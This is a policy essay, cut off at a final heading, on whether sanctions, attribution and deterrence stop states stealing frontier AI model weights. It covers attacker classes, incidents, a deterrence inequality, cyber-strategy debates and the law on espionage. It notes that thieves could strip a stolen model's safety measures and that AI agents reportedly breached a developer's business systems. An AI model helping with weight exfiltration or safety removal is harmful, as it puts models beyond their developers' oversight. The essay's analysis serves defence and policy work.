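# Political costs, attribution and deterrence as limits on state theft of AI model weights

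## Why being able to steal a model is not the same as deciding to

A few companies spend heavily to train frontier AI models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable models of their day. Each model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it with enough computing power. Security researchers have spent several years studying how a foreign state might steal these files and how a company might stop it. A state that is able to steal a model must still decide whether to do so. The theft may be discovered, the victim's government may respond with sanctions, expulsions or something harsher, and the state's leaders may decide that the model is not worth the trouble. Analysts disagree about how strongly these risks deter states, and a company or government that overestimates their effect will spend too little on its defences.

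### What the thief would take

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a model's weights as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to improve the model's answers, and the finished weights contain nearly everything the developer paid for. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants equivalent weights without stealing them needs the same computing power, data and know-how.

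A thief needs far less. RAND names two requirements. The first is the model's architecture (the plan by which the numbers fit together), which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. The second is the computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. That estimate covers a single user's questions. A state that wanted the model to serve its ministries or speed up its own AI research would need data centres full of chips, so the stolen weights are worth more to states that have them.

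A thief who steals a model's weights takes a copy, so the owner may not notice the theft and cannot get the copy back. While a model is closed, meaning that customers reach it only through the developer's servers, the company can refuse requests and ban accounts. It loses these controls over a stolen copy, which runs on other hardware. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), exfiltration (copying the weights out) removes a model from its developer's control entirely, and adversaries can then train away its safety measures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could distribute the stripped version at scale, and that the victim's country could lose years of technological lead. Court orders and software updates cannot reach such a copy. The stolen model does stay as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer's later models improve. Punishment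 can hurt the thief but cannot restore what the victim had, so the threat of punishment is useful mainly if it prevents the theft.

News reports often confuse weight theft with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends the target a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It must already have a decent model and pay for the further training, and it ends up with an imitation of some of the target's abilities. It also has to use the developer's own service, where the company can look for suspicious traffic, and it cannot copy a model that the company has not yet opened to customers. Weight theft yields the model itself, including abilities that the developer blocks for the public. Distillation is already common. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six China-based firms of it, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI,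 CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### The most capable thief

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", from a hobbyist with a few days and $1,000 to the best intelligence services working on their highest priorities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. The top class, OC5, covers operations in which up to about 1,000 people work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Their expertise in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations is years ahead of the public state of the art, and they can draw on legal cover, the interception of communications, and infrastructure that their state has built over decades. Only a handful of operations by the most capable states belong in this class. An OC4 operation, one class down, involves about 100 people for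 a year and up to $10 million, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 of those a year.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable class of attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), security varies across the industry and may not be enough to stop sophisticated attackers, and some developers have made no public commitments about it.

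RAND's study also suggests that capability is only part of the matter. It lists 38 routes to a company's weights, from tricking employees to armed break-in and military takeover, and gives experts' scores for how feasible each one is for each class of attacker. The scores had to cover whether the weakness exists in the target, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. A low score can thus reflect a lack of skill or an unwillingness to act. A large state has enough soldiers to send some into a foreign data centre, but the likely consequences deter it. Secret hacking carries a smaller risk of the same kind, though it is hard to judge how much smaller.

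### What the public record shows

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. RAND wrote in 2024 that one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly in at least one case, and arguably two. These statements are compatible because RAND's evidence consists of press accounts of two leaks, of a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024, and neither was reported as a break-in by a state.

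Several incidents in late 2026 come closer. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports from the company's statement of 9 November that the compromised data included model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, mentions partly built models. This looks like a theft of weights, but Fireworks specialises in open models, whose weights are already public, and nothing in these accounts shows that the intruders got the weights of a leading closed model or that a state was involved. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators traced the first breach to a well-known criminal group with financial motives. UNN reports that nobody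 has yet identified the second set of attackers.

Two other cases from October involve frontier developers themselves. Cathedral, a startup that builds cyber tools for the US government, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, through flaws in other firms' business software. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic says the agents did not reach source code or weights. Federal agents also arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, but not of taking weights. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI venture.

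There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model, but this is weak evidence that states are holding back. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. There would be no confirmed case if states had decided against the theft, which would be evidence that political costs work, but also if they had tried and failed, or if one had succeeded and kept it secret.

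### The decision written as an inequality

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by changing what they expect to follow. Deterrence by denial does this by making the act unlikely to succeed: if a company keeps its weights on a few isolated machines, a would-be thief may conclude that the attempt is futile. Deterrence by punishment leaves the chance of success alone and threatens costs afterwards. A simple expected-value comparison shows where each of them acts. A state that cares only about expected gains and losses will steal if

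pV > C + d·a·r·L

where

- p is the chance that the operation succeeds, and V the value of the weights to the state;
- C is the cost of the operation;
- d is the chance that the victim discovers it;
- a is the chance that, once discovered, the operation is traced to the right state;
- r is the chance that, once traced, it draws a serious response;
- L is the loss which that response causes the thief.

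The left side is the expected gain. On the right, the state always incurs C, but incurs L only if discovery, attribution and response all follow, so their probabilities are multiplied. The last term does not contain p because a victim can also notice and punish a failed attempt. Denial lowers p and raises C. The threat of punishment works by raising r and L, but it also depends on d and a, since a government cannot punish a theft it has not noticed or cannot trace.

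Rearranging the inequality shows that the threatened loss L deters theft only if it exceeds (pV − C) / (d·a·r). In an invented example, the weights are worth $20 billion to the state (V), and the operation costs $1 billion (C) and has a 50% chance of success (p). The victim has a 50% chance of discovering the operation (d), attribution then succeeds 80% of the time (a), and a serious response follows in 25% of attributed cases (r). The expected gain after costs is $9 billion and the chance of a serious response is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1, so the threatened loss must exceed $90 billion. If the victim's government responded in 75% of attributed cases, the combined chance would rise to 0.3 and the loss would only have to exceed $30 billion.

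Changing one assumption at a time, while keeping the others as in the first version, shows which ones matter. The figures are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| Change to the example | pV − C | d·a·r | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.1 | 90 |
| Serious response three times in four | 9 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Discovery, attribution and response all certain | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Chance of success falls to 0.25 | 4 | 0.1 | 40 |
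| Operation costs nothing | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Weights worth 2 instead of 20 | 0 | 0.1 | none |

Doubt about whether the victim would respond makes the required threat ten times as large. The cost of the operation hardly matters if the prize is large, and for a leading cyber power that cost may well be below $1 billion. RAND points out that such states reuse tools and infrastructure they already own, so one more attack adds much less than its full cost. Denial alone could deter the theft, but in this example only by pushing the chance of success below 5%, where the expected gain no longer covers the $1 billion.

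The last row shows how heavily the result depends on V, the number outsiders know least about. V is what the stolen model adds to what the state could get in other ways, and those other ways are improving. The Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download its model Kimi K3, which the company says trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed frontier models on certain tasks, CBS News reports. A state that can use Kimi K3 gains less from stealing a model already on sale than from stealing an unreleased one, especially if the unreleased model could speed up the state's own AI research. V also depends on how the thief uses the copy. Offering it to the public raises d and a because the developer could recognise its own work, while using it in secret keeps both low but gives up part of the value.

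### Where the inequality falls short

Leaders act on their own estimates of these chances, which may be wrong. Suppose an intelligence service trusts its concealment and tells its government that the combined chance of discovery, attribution and response is one in a hundred, when it is really one in ten. The loss needed to deter the theft then rises from $90 billion to $900 billion, and a threat that should have worked fails. A victim's secret skill at tracing intruders does not correct the error, because the thief does not know about it. Nervous leaders may also overestimate the chances and leave alone a model they could have stolen at little risk.

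The inequality also treats the state as a single decision-maker. In practice, an intelligence agency may get the credit for a successful theft while the foreign ministry, exporters and banks bear the losses. If the agency can act without asking, L barely affects its decision. Agencies seem more likely to have this freedom with cheaper operations. A head of government will probably hear about a billion-dollar project lasting years, but can hardly approve each of 100 or more smaller ones a year. If a royal or a well-connected businessman with his own ventures pays an insider, it may be unclear even inside the country whether the state decided anything.

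A leader may treat a small risk of war as a reason not to steal a model, whatever the expected gain, and no dollar figure for L captures that. The model's value can also be impossible to express in dollars. If a government believes that the leading AI model will determine which country is militarily dominant, it may accept almost any sanction to get it, and then only denial, or a threat to something it values as highly, could deter it.

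## Three views on whether political costs hold states back

Writers on state hacking disagree about how large the political costs of a theft are and how often they change a government's decision. Sceptics think the penalties for spying are so small and uncertain that a determined state will ignore them. The marginal view is that penalties, defences and trade ties together prevent some thefts and make others less harmful, though they never end the practice. A newer argument is that stealing frontier weights may provoke a harsher response than spying usually does, because the thief gains a working capability as well as information. Much of the literature concerns hacking in general and predates serious worry about model weights, so each argument needs some adapting to apply to them.

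### Why sceptics expect the theft to go ahead

Governments spy on each other constantly and expect others to spy on them. In 2015 intruders copied the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and US officials suspected China of directing the operation. Yet a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency called it "honorable espionage work" (Masahiro Kurosaki, *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, 2026). A victim who thinks this way has little reason to punish the thief. If the same attitude prevailed after a theft of weights, the chance of a serious response (r in the inequality above) would be close to zero, and the size of the threatened penalty would hardly matter.

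Two American scholars, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, have built a theory on this kind of observation. Fischerkeller works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research institute. Harknett is a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati and was scholar in residence in 2016 at US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks. *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2017) argues that the US policy of deterring hackers and promoting rules of behaviour does not fit the way cyberspace works.

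Harknett gives the reasoning in an interview, Fifth Domain's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017). Before 1945, he says, a country's security depended on its ability to hold off an attacker. Once one aircraft could destroy a city with one bomb, defence no longer offered safety, so strategists tried to prevent attacks by convincing opponents that attacking would bring ruin. Harknett thinks this worked for nuclear weapons because nobody could contest the threatened destruction. Conventional threats deter less reliably because a general can hope to defeat the force behind them, and Harknett thinks threats in cyberspace are even easier to contest.

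Cyberspace also has no period of calm for deterrence to preserve. Networks connect to one another, so rivals are always in contact. Software and hardware keep changing, and almost anyone can afford to try an attack. Harknett calls this an "offense-persistent" environment, in which a defender can stop a given attack but doing so barely reduces the attackers' capacity to try again.

The inequality describes a single decision to steal, whereas Harknett's account suggests a long series of attempts. If each attempt independently has only a 5% chance of reaching the weights, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But repetition also gives the victim more chances to punish. If each attempt carries the 10% chance of a serious response from the earlier example, the chance of at least one such response over 20 attempts is about 88%. The sceptics must therefore also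 assume that governments treat most intrusions as routine and let them pass.

Fischerkeller (2020), in *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace*, defends something close to that premise, using a concept from disputes over land. A fait accompli is a limited gain that one state takes at another's expense, expecting the victim to give way rather than escalate. His examples include the OPM theft, Chinese theft of intellectual property, and North Korea's theft of $2 billion from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges for its weapons programmes. He cites estimates that the intellectual property theft costs the US economy $250 billion to $600 billion a year. Neither China nor North Korea had to threaten or bargain. "It's about seeing an opportunity and seizing it," he writes. Weight theft would fit the pattern closely, since retaliation is risky and cannot bring the copy back.

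On land, the usual remedy is a clearer warning, because the aggressor exploits doubt about which acts will bring a military response. Fischerkeller thinks clearer warnings would do little in cyberspace, where the aggressor exploits flaws in the technology itself. His example is EternalBlue, a flaw that became public in April 2017. Within seven months, attackers had used it for ransomware, a purely destructive attack, a program that targeted bank customers and cryptocurrency mining. No government could have foreseen and forbidden all these uses in time. This argument is weaker for model weights, because a government can name them in advance as off limits without guessing which flaw thieves will use or what they will do with the copy.

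In place of deterrence, Fischerkeller and Harknett propose persistent engagement, in which a state's cyber forces continuously look for weaknesses in their own side's systems and the adversary's, and close or exploit them before the adversary can act. In one of Fischerkeller's examples, the National Security Agency told Microsoft about a critical flaw in Windows 10, which Microsoft patched in January 2020. In others, Cyber Command publishes adversaries' malicious software so that others can protect themselves, and it reportedly exploited weaknesses in the systems of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, to defend the 2018 US elections. These measures work by denial, so they could stop even a thief who does not fear punishment.

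Cyber Command has followed this approach for about eight years. The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* defends it by arguing that the escalation its early critics feared has not happened. Jason Healey, who has twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, and the political scientist Jack Snyder are unconvinced. Their *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026) finds no obvious fall in the number or severity of attacks by states over those years. This is evidence against persistent engagement, but it doesn't undermine the view that deterrence fails against such attacks, since they might have continued under deterrence too. It is also impossible to observe how many attacks there would have been without the policy.

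Sceptics accept that some consequences restrain states. Fischerkeller and Harknett, in an essay for Lawfare, accept deterrence as the basis of strategy in armed conflict and reject it only for competition short of that. According to a review in War on the Rocks, *Cyber Persistence Theory*, their later book with Emily Goldman of Cyber Command, argues that threats of force do not dissuade hackers because the threatened violence is out of proportion to the harm the hackers do. Fischerkeller also observes that states routinely avoid operations that could justify an armed reply. Fear of war therefore already limits how far states go online, and sceptics claim that threats achieve little below that limit.

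Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* comes close to applying this reasoning to weights. Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, examines Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the theory that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival alone reach superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field). He doubts that China would attack US data centres, partly because it might never fall far behind if it could still steal poorly secured weights late in the race. He regards cyberattacks between states as already normal, and his list of hostile acts, which runs from cyberattacks on training runs to nuclear detonations, does not include theft. He does not argue outright that penalties would fail to stop a theft.

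Delaney gives a reason to think a rival would value the weights enormously. He estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. A government that expected this would probably put up with sanctions. The estimate is his own judgement about a technology that does not yet exist. He also notes that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even if it had the same models.

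### Why costs might still change some decisions

Healey and Snyder attribute one of the steepest falls in hostile hacking to sustained US political pressure. In 2013 Tom Donilon, President Obama's national security adviser, publicly told China that its theft of companies' secrets put the countries' overall relations at risk. China later cut such operations drastically, according to US officials and the security company FireEye, and in 2015 the two presidents agreed that neither government would hack companies for commercial advantage. If Healey and Snyder are right about the cause, China stole less because of the political costs, despite a strong economic motive to keep stealing.

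In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye explains how this could happen. He thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons misleads people about hacking. Nuclear deterrence has to prevent every attack, but governments' efforts to deter crime are worthwhile even though crime continues. Nye identifies four means of deterrence.

| Means | How it discourages an intrusion | Must the victim trace the intruder? | Whom it affects, according to Nye |
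|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The intruder expects costs afterwards | Yes | States and criminals, though slow attribution blunts it |
| Denial | The attempt looks futile or too expensive | No | Criminals and small states; major intelligence services get through most defences |
| Entanglement | The intrusion also harms the intruder's own interests | No | Major trading states such as China; hardly North Korea |
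| Norms | The intruder's reputation suffers | To some degree | Major states more than isolated ones |

Punishment need not take the same form as the offence. Nye borrows a ladder of responses from the defence analyst Martin Libicki, which rises from diplomatic steps through economic and cyber measures to physical force and finally nuclear weapons. A government can therefore answer a theft of weights with sanctions rather than a cyber operation. Nye concedes to sceptics of denial that a major military or intelligence agency will probably penetrate most defences given time and effort. He still sees value in defending against such agencies because it uses up their time and resources, and because a difficult operation and a likely penalty may together deter a state that neither would stop alone.

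Entanglement means that two countries depend on each other so much that an attack on one also hurts the other. Nye recounts that in 2009 the Chinese military urged its government to sell some of its huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank objected that the sale would impose large costs on China, and the government sided with the bank. Stealing a model's weights is different because trade and the developer's own service continue as before. Nye acknowledges that a precise attack on a minor economic target may do the attacker little harm unless the victim retaliates. For weight theft, trade ties matter mainly because the victim can withdraw chips, cloud computing or access to its market. This is a form of punishment, so the victim must know who stole the weights.

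Norms face a similar difficulty. Nye doubts that governments could ban hacking tools, since the same program can be harmless or harmful depending on its user, and he favours a taboo on certain targets. The United States proposed a rule that in peacetime states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. That rule would not obviously cover weight theft, because a model still works after someone copies it. Taboos also take time to develop. In the 1950s US forces treated small nuclear weapons as ordinary equipment, and Nye thinks that seventy years of non-use since 1945 have done much to make using them so costly politically. He placed norms for cyberspace at the first stage of this process, perhaps entering the second.

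Nye argues that whether deterrence works in cyberspace "depends on how, who, and what". In his example from the Second World War, threats of retaliation did not stop the bombing of cities, but he thinks they did keep Hitler from using chemical weapons against Britain and the United States. Japan, however, used chemical weapons against Chinese soldiers and civilians. Nye also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". Lindsay expects adversaries to keep attacking targets that are important but not the most important. On this view, deterring the theft of frontier weights depends heavily on whether governments count them among the most important targets.

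For example, suppose the victim's government threatens a loss of $30 billion and the combined chance of discovery, attribution and response is 0.1, as before. The state then expects to lose $3 billion, so it will drop every theft whose expected gain after costs is less than that. These might include the theft of a model already on sale, if freely available models are nearly as good. The state will still go ahead with the theft in the earlier example, which brings an expected $9 billion. A fixed threat therefore deters the less valuable thefts but not the most valuable ones. To deter those as well, the threat must grow with the value of what the state steals.

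Gil Gekker and his co-authors take the marginal view in *AI Security Priorities*, which calls for a national AI deterrence strategy. They want to shift adversaries' calculations enough to make hostile acts against US AI companies rarer and less severe, and do not aim for perfect deterrence. They argue that adversaries may now reasonably regard the risk of stealing AI assets as acceptable because the United States has not said how it would respond. Several of the contributors work for firms that sell AI security services, but the commercial interests they disclose concern other recommendations, such as testing and auditing.

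Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* applies the same logic to distillation. It describes "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost" for the Chinese laboratories involved, and treats this as a policy failure that could be corrected by sanctions that escalate if the conduct continues. On this reading, past thefts show little about what punishment can do, because governments have seldom seriously tried it. The article also contains some evidence for the sceptics. It reports that Chinese firms found a new way round each US restriction on AI chips, through stockpiling, smuggling, front companies or rented computers abroad. A threat against weight theft might similarly push a state towards insiders, intermediaries or distillation. On the marginal view, that would still be a gain if the substitute yielded less than the weights.

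Making thefts rarer may also help less with weights than with other secrets. A state that steals plans from five aircraft makers instead of ten gets roughly half the benefit. But if it steals the weights of the best model once, it has that model, and abandoning four other attempts makes little difference. Partial deterrence still helps if it delays a theft by a year, because the stolen model is then a year older and models currently improve a lot in that time. Deterring only some states also helps, because fewer governments then have a copy.

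### Why weights might be a special case

This argument rests on a distinction made by Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University in Japan. He writes that the OPM records were information about a capability, whereas "model weights are that capability itself". Personnel files may help an intelligence service find people to recruit, but it must still recruit them. Stolen plans for a jet engine are useless to a country without the factories and engineers to build it. A thief can use a stolen model as soon as it has the computers to run it, so taking one is more like stealing a finished engine.

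He goes too far when he adds that a state loses the capability when it loses the asset. The thief takes a copy, so the developer loses only sole possession, which is worth little if several rivals have models nearly as good. The special-case argument is therefore much stronger for an unreleased model well ahead of its competitors than for frontier models in general.

For any of this to deter a thief, the victim must also be likely to respond more harshly than governments usually do to spying, and the thief must expect it. Kurosaki does not argue that either condition holds. He argues that the law has a gap, because a theft of weights damages nothing and leaves the victim's systems working, which makes it hard to call a violation under the legal positions of the United States and Britain. The victim can still use unfriendly but lawful responses such as sanctions and expulsions, but has no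 clear legal basis for anything stronger. His article therefore gives a victim a motive to go beyond the usual responses to spying, but also a reason to hesitate.

The sceptics' own arguments support the second step. Fischerkeller defines the fait accompli as a *limited* gain, which the victim accepts because escalating would do it more harm than the loss. If a government believed that the stolen model would decide which country was militarily dominant, the gain would no longer be limited, and the reasoning that makes ordinary data theft safe for the thief would not apply. The reviewer of *Cyber Persistence Theory* argued that threats of force look excessive beside the harm that hackers usually do, but they would look less excessive if the harm were the loss of a decisive military lead.

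Healey and Snyder draw a related distinction between two kinds of rivalry. In a balanced competition, each side wants as much as it can get but doesn't expect to dominate, and both can hold back without an agreement because escalation is not worth it. In a competition for dominance, defeat is so damaging that each side takes greater risks before giving way. They think US leaders now lean towards dominance in cyberspace, and they warn that rivals disagree about which kind of competition they are in and what its rules are. A state might steal weights believing this was ordinary intelligence work, while the victim saw an attempt to overturn the balance of power.

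Fischerkeller and Harknett hold that rivals learn the limits of acceptable behaviour by acting and watching the response. No state theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed, so states have not had the chance to learn where the limit lies for such theft. That uncertainty could lead a cautious leader to leave the weights alone, while a bolder one could look at the OPM case and conclude that the victim will complain and do little else.

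In the special-case argument, the threatened loss L in the inequality grows with the value V of the weights, unlike a fixed threat of sanctions. Sceptics can reasonably reply that whatever makes the weights valuable enough for the victim to risk a confrontation also makes them valuable to the thief, who may then be willing to risk one too. The argument therefore works only if L grows faster than V, which is plausible if the victim's response might include war.

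### Four questions that divide the views

If international law permits the theft, a victim that keeps to the law can respond only with unfriendly but lawful measures, which limits the loss it can threaten. If the theft breaks the law, the victim may also take countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, and other states have a clearer ground for joining in. Sceptics would expect the legal position to make little difference to a state that steals in secret. It matters more on the marginal view, because a recognised rule would give other states a basis for imposing the reputational costs Nye describes.

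*Would the victim notice the theft and trace it to the right state?* Fischerkeller, in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), gives skilled operators' ability to hide their identity as one of the main reasons for abandoning deterrence. Nye thinks attribution is a matter of degree and is often good enough to support some punishment. The special-case argument depends most on attribution, because a government will want to be very sure of the culprit before it risks a confrontation with a major power.

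*Has punishment worked before?* Both camps cite China's theft of company secrets. Fischerkeller points to its scale, and Healey and Snyder point to its decline after 2013. The camps disagree partly about how long the decline lasted and partly about whether the thefts stopped or continued in a form that was harder to see. If penalties have never produced a lasting change even for ordinary trade secrets, they seem unlikely to protect model weights, which are more valuable. If they have, sceptics must explain why weights would be different, perhaps by pointing to their greater value.

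The special-case argument fails if governments would not treat the theft of model weights as more than spying. If they would, sceptics would have to give up much of their case, because it rests on victims letting most intrusions pass. The marginal view can survive either way, although the amount of deterrence it implies for the most valuable models would depend on the answer. No government has yet had to respond publicly to such a theft, so the only evidence is what governments have said about weights and how they have treated comparable losses.

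## What international law and state practice say about spying

International law has no general ban on peacetime spying. A government that catches a foreign spy can try him under its own criminal law and expel the diplomats who ran him, but most governments and international lawyers do not think that spying in itself breaks a duty the spy's state owes to the victim state. They accept that a spy's methods can break such a duty, for instance when a diplomat runs the operation from an embassy. Governments disagree about whether a state breaks international law by copying data over a network from abroad without causing damage. The answer affects how a country may lawfully respond when another state steals a model's weights from one of its companies.

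### Why most lawyers think spying is lawful

In international law a state may do whatever no rule forbids. Some rules come from treaties and others from custom, which forms when states consistently act a certain way and believe the law obliges them to. Neither bans spying. Governments outlaw spying against themselves but spy on others, and some have passed laws that authorise them to do so.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, is the nearest thing to a standard account. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, brought together the legal experts who wrote it, one of whom explains it in Jensen (2018), *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. The manual has no legal force and gives the experts' view of the law as of June 2016, though more than fifty governments attended meetings where they could comment on drafts. Under its Rule 32, peacetime cyber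 espionage "does not per se violate international law", although the way a state carries it out may. The experts defined cyber espionage as using cyber tools to gather information, or try to, in secret or under false pretences, which covers copying weights.

The experts disagreed about particular methods. Most thought that copying data from abroad broke no rule. A few (in the manual, normally one or two) thought that a theft could be severe enough to be unlawful. The victim of a frontier-model theft would want to rely on that opinion but could cite few lawyers who support it. By contrast, most of the experts thought that an agent who enters a country and plugs a USB stick into a government computer violates its sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory. The others treated spying as an exception to sovereignty.

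CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a worked example for lawyers, describes a case close to weight theft. A military unit copies hundreds of terabytes of data from high-tech companies abroad, with help from a diplomat at the local embassy and an insider at one of the companies. According to the analysis, the foreign state is responsible for the diplomat's actions, and for the insider's if he acted on its instructions. The unit's own hacking, done from its home country, does not put the state in breach of any rule. There is also no separate rule against economic espionage. The 2015 US-China agreement introduced a norm against commercial cyber theft, as HCSS's *Responding to Chinese Economic Espionage* (2021) notes, but it was a political promise between two governments.

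The victim in that scenario might still argue that the operation should be judged as a whole. According to interface's *Cyber red flags*, the Tallinn experts agreed that one unlawful element makes a cyber espionage operation unlawful, so the embassy's involvement could make the hacking unlawful too. A state that wanted the strongest legal defence would therefore steal the weights remotely, without using an insider or its embassy.

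A minority of scholars argue that much cyber espionage is already illegal. The international lawyer Russell Buchan bases this view on the spy entering another state's territory, or the networks on it, without consent. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), whose author has made the case jointly with Buchan, extends the argument to physical spying abroad. Opponents reply that states spy so routinely that customary law must contain an exception for it. Buchan answers that secret conduct cannot create custom, because other states have no chance to accept or reject it.

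The International Court of Justice's *Nicaragua* judgment gives him some support. As Kurosaki explains, the court held that a breach weakens a customary rule only if the state claims a right to act that way, so a state that spies and then denies it does not weaken the rule. This reasoning fits China and Russia, which deny the best-known intrusions that others attribute to them, but it fits less well with governments that openly authorise foreign spying by statute or publicly maintain that it is lawful.

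### What counts as a breach of sovereignty

Suppose a foreign intelligence service, working from its own country, gets into a private data centre over the internet and copies the weights of an unreleased model. It deletes nothing, the computers keep working, and the evidence clearly identifies the state responsible. Views of the law differ on whether this violates the victim state's sovereignty.

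| Government or group | What it regards as a breach of sovereignty | Is this theft a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | Any unauthorised access by a state, however harmless | Yes |
| France | Any cyberattack by a state on French systems, including one on the confidentiality of data | Yes by this definition, but France left cyber espionage out of its analysis |
| China | Its declared policy condemns cyber espionage and the theft of "important data" | Yes by its declared policy |
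| Austria | Damage, some losses of function, interference with government; industrial cyber espionage "may also" qualify | Possibly |
| Tallinn Manual and most Western states | Physical damage, loss of function, or interference with government functions | No |
| United Kingdom | It does not accept that sovereignty is yet a rule a state can break | No |
| United States | It has not committed itself, but denies that remote operations are unlawful in themselves | Probably not |

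The African Union adopted its position in January 2024 on behalf of 55 member states, and CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)* reprints it. The Union expressly rejects any minimum level of harm for a cyber operation to be unlawful, arguing that a threshold would in practice favour the most powerful states because technical abilities differ so widely. Opinio Juris calls the position unsurprising, because nearly all the members are far more likely to suffer such operations than to launch them. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that it has become very hard to maintain that harmless cyber espionage is lawful, since so many states have said the opposite. But customary law depends heavily on the practice and beliefs of the states most affected, not on a majority vote, and for frontier models those states are above all the United States and China.

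France only partly supports this view. Roguski (2019), in *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace*, points out that the French defence ministry's 2019 paper treats penetration of a French system as a violation, even if nothing else happens. By that logic, most cyber espionage would be illegal. Yet the ministry also wrote that espionage is not illegal in itself, and declined to examine cyber espionage.

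French practice since then has also been cautious. In July 2026 France accused a unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, of taking a significant amount of data in February 2025 from a research institute that works for the French defence industry. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) condemns the intrusions as contrary to UN norms of responsible behaviour and reports new EU sanctions on nine people and four organisations. It doesn't allege a breach of sovereignty, although France already had a legal argument for doing so and the case was about as close to weight theft as ordinary espionage comes.

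In 2024 Austria went further than most Western states by stating that industrial cyber espionage against corporations "within a state's territory may also violate the state's sovereignty" (CCDCOE, *National position of Austria (2024)*). Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* calls this a clear departure from how states usually treat the subject. It finds no explanation in the Austrian paper of why breaking into a chip manufacturer's network would be a violation if other unauthorised access is not. The wording is also ambiguous. "Within a state's territory" could refer to spies who are present in the country, and most of the Tallinn experts already thought that such spies' activities violated sovereignty.

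An example from Austria could be more relevant to an AI company. A state breaks into another country's foreign ministry network, and the ministry has to shut everything down and build a temporary replacement while it cleans the system. Austria regards this as a violation even though the intruder only wanted information. An AI company that discovered a theft might also have to take its training clusters offline. Its government could then argue that the theft had caused a loss of function, which would bring the case closer to meeting the Tallinn test. The argument is uncertain, because the victim would be a company rather than a ministry and would have chosen the shutdown itself.

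In 2018 the United Kingdom's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that current international law had no rule of territorial sovereignty for cyber operations. Britain relies instead on the ban on intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another in matters the other is free to decide for itself. Kurosaki thinks a theft of weights is even harder to challenge on this basis, since it deprives a country of an asset without forcing its government to do anything.

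The American position is harder to classify. In 2021 the United States accepted that a cyber operation could violate international law in certain circumstances, but it did not commit to an independent rule of sovereignty. According to an American statement in CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, remote operations on another state's computers do not in themselves violate international law, perhaps most clearly when they have little or no effect. Opinio Juris lists the United States among the states that require some harm for a violation, while Just Security groups it with Canada and New Zealand as states that regard pure espionage as unregulated. On either reading, the United States would probably regard a quiet theft of weights as lawful under international law.

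China has promoted the idea of "cyber sovereignty" since at least 2015, when President Xi Jinping said that no state should support cyber activities that undermine another country's national security. Yet Western governments regard China as one of the most prolific intruders into foreign networks. If a Chinese agency stole weights, other states could cite China's own stated view of the law against it, but the United States would be in an awkward position because it has never accepted the rule it would be accusing China of breaking.

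### What a victim may do in reply
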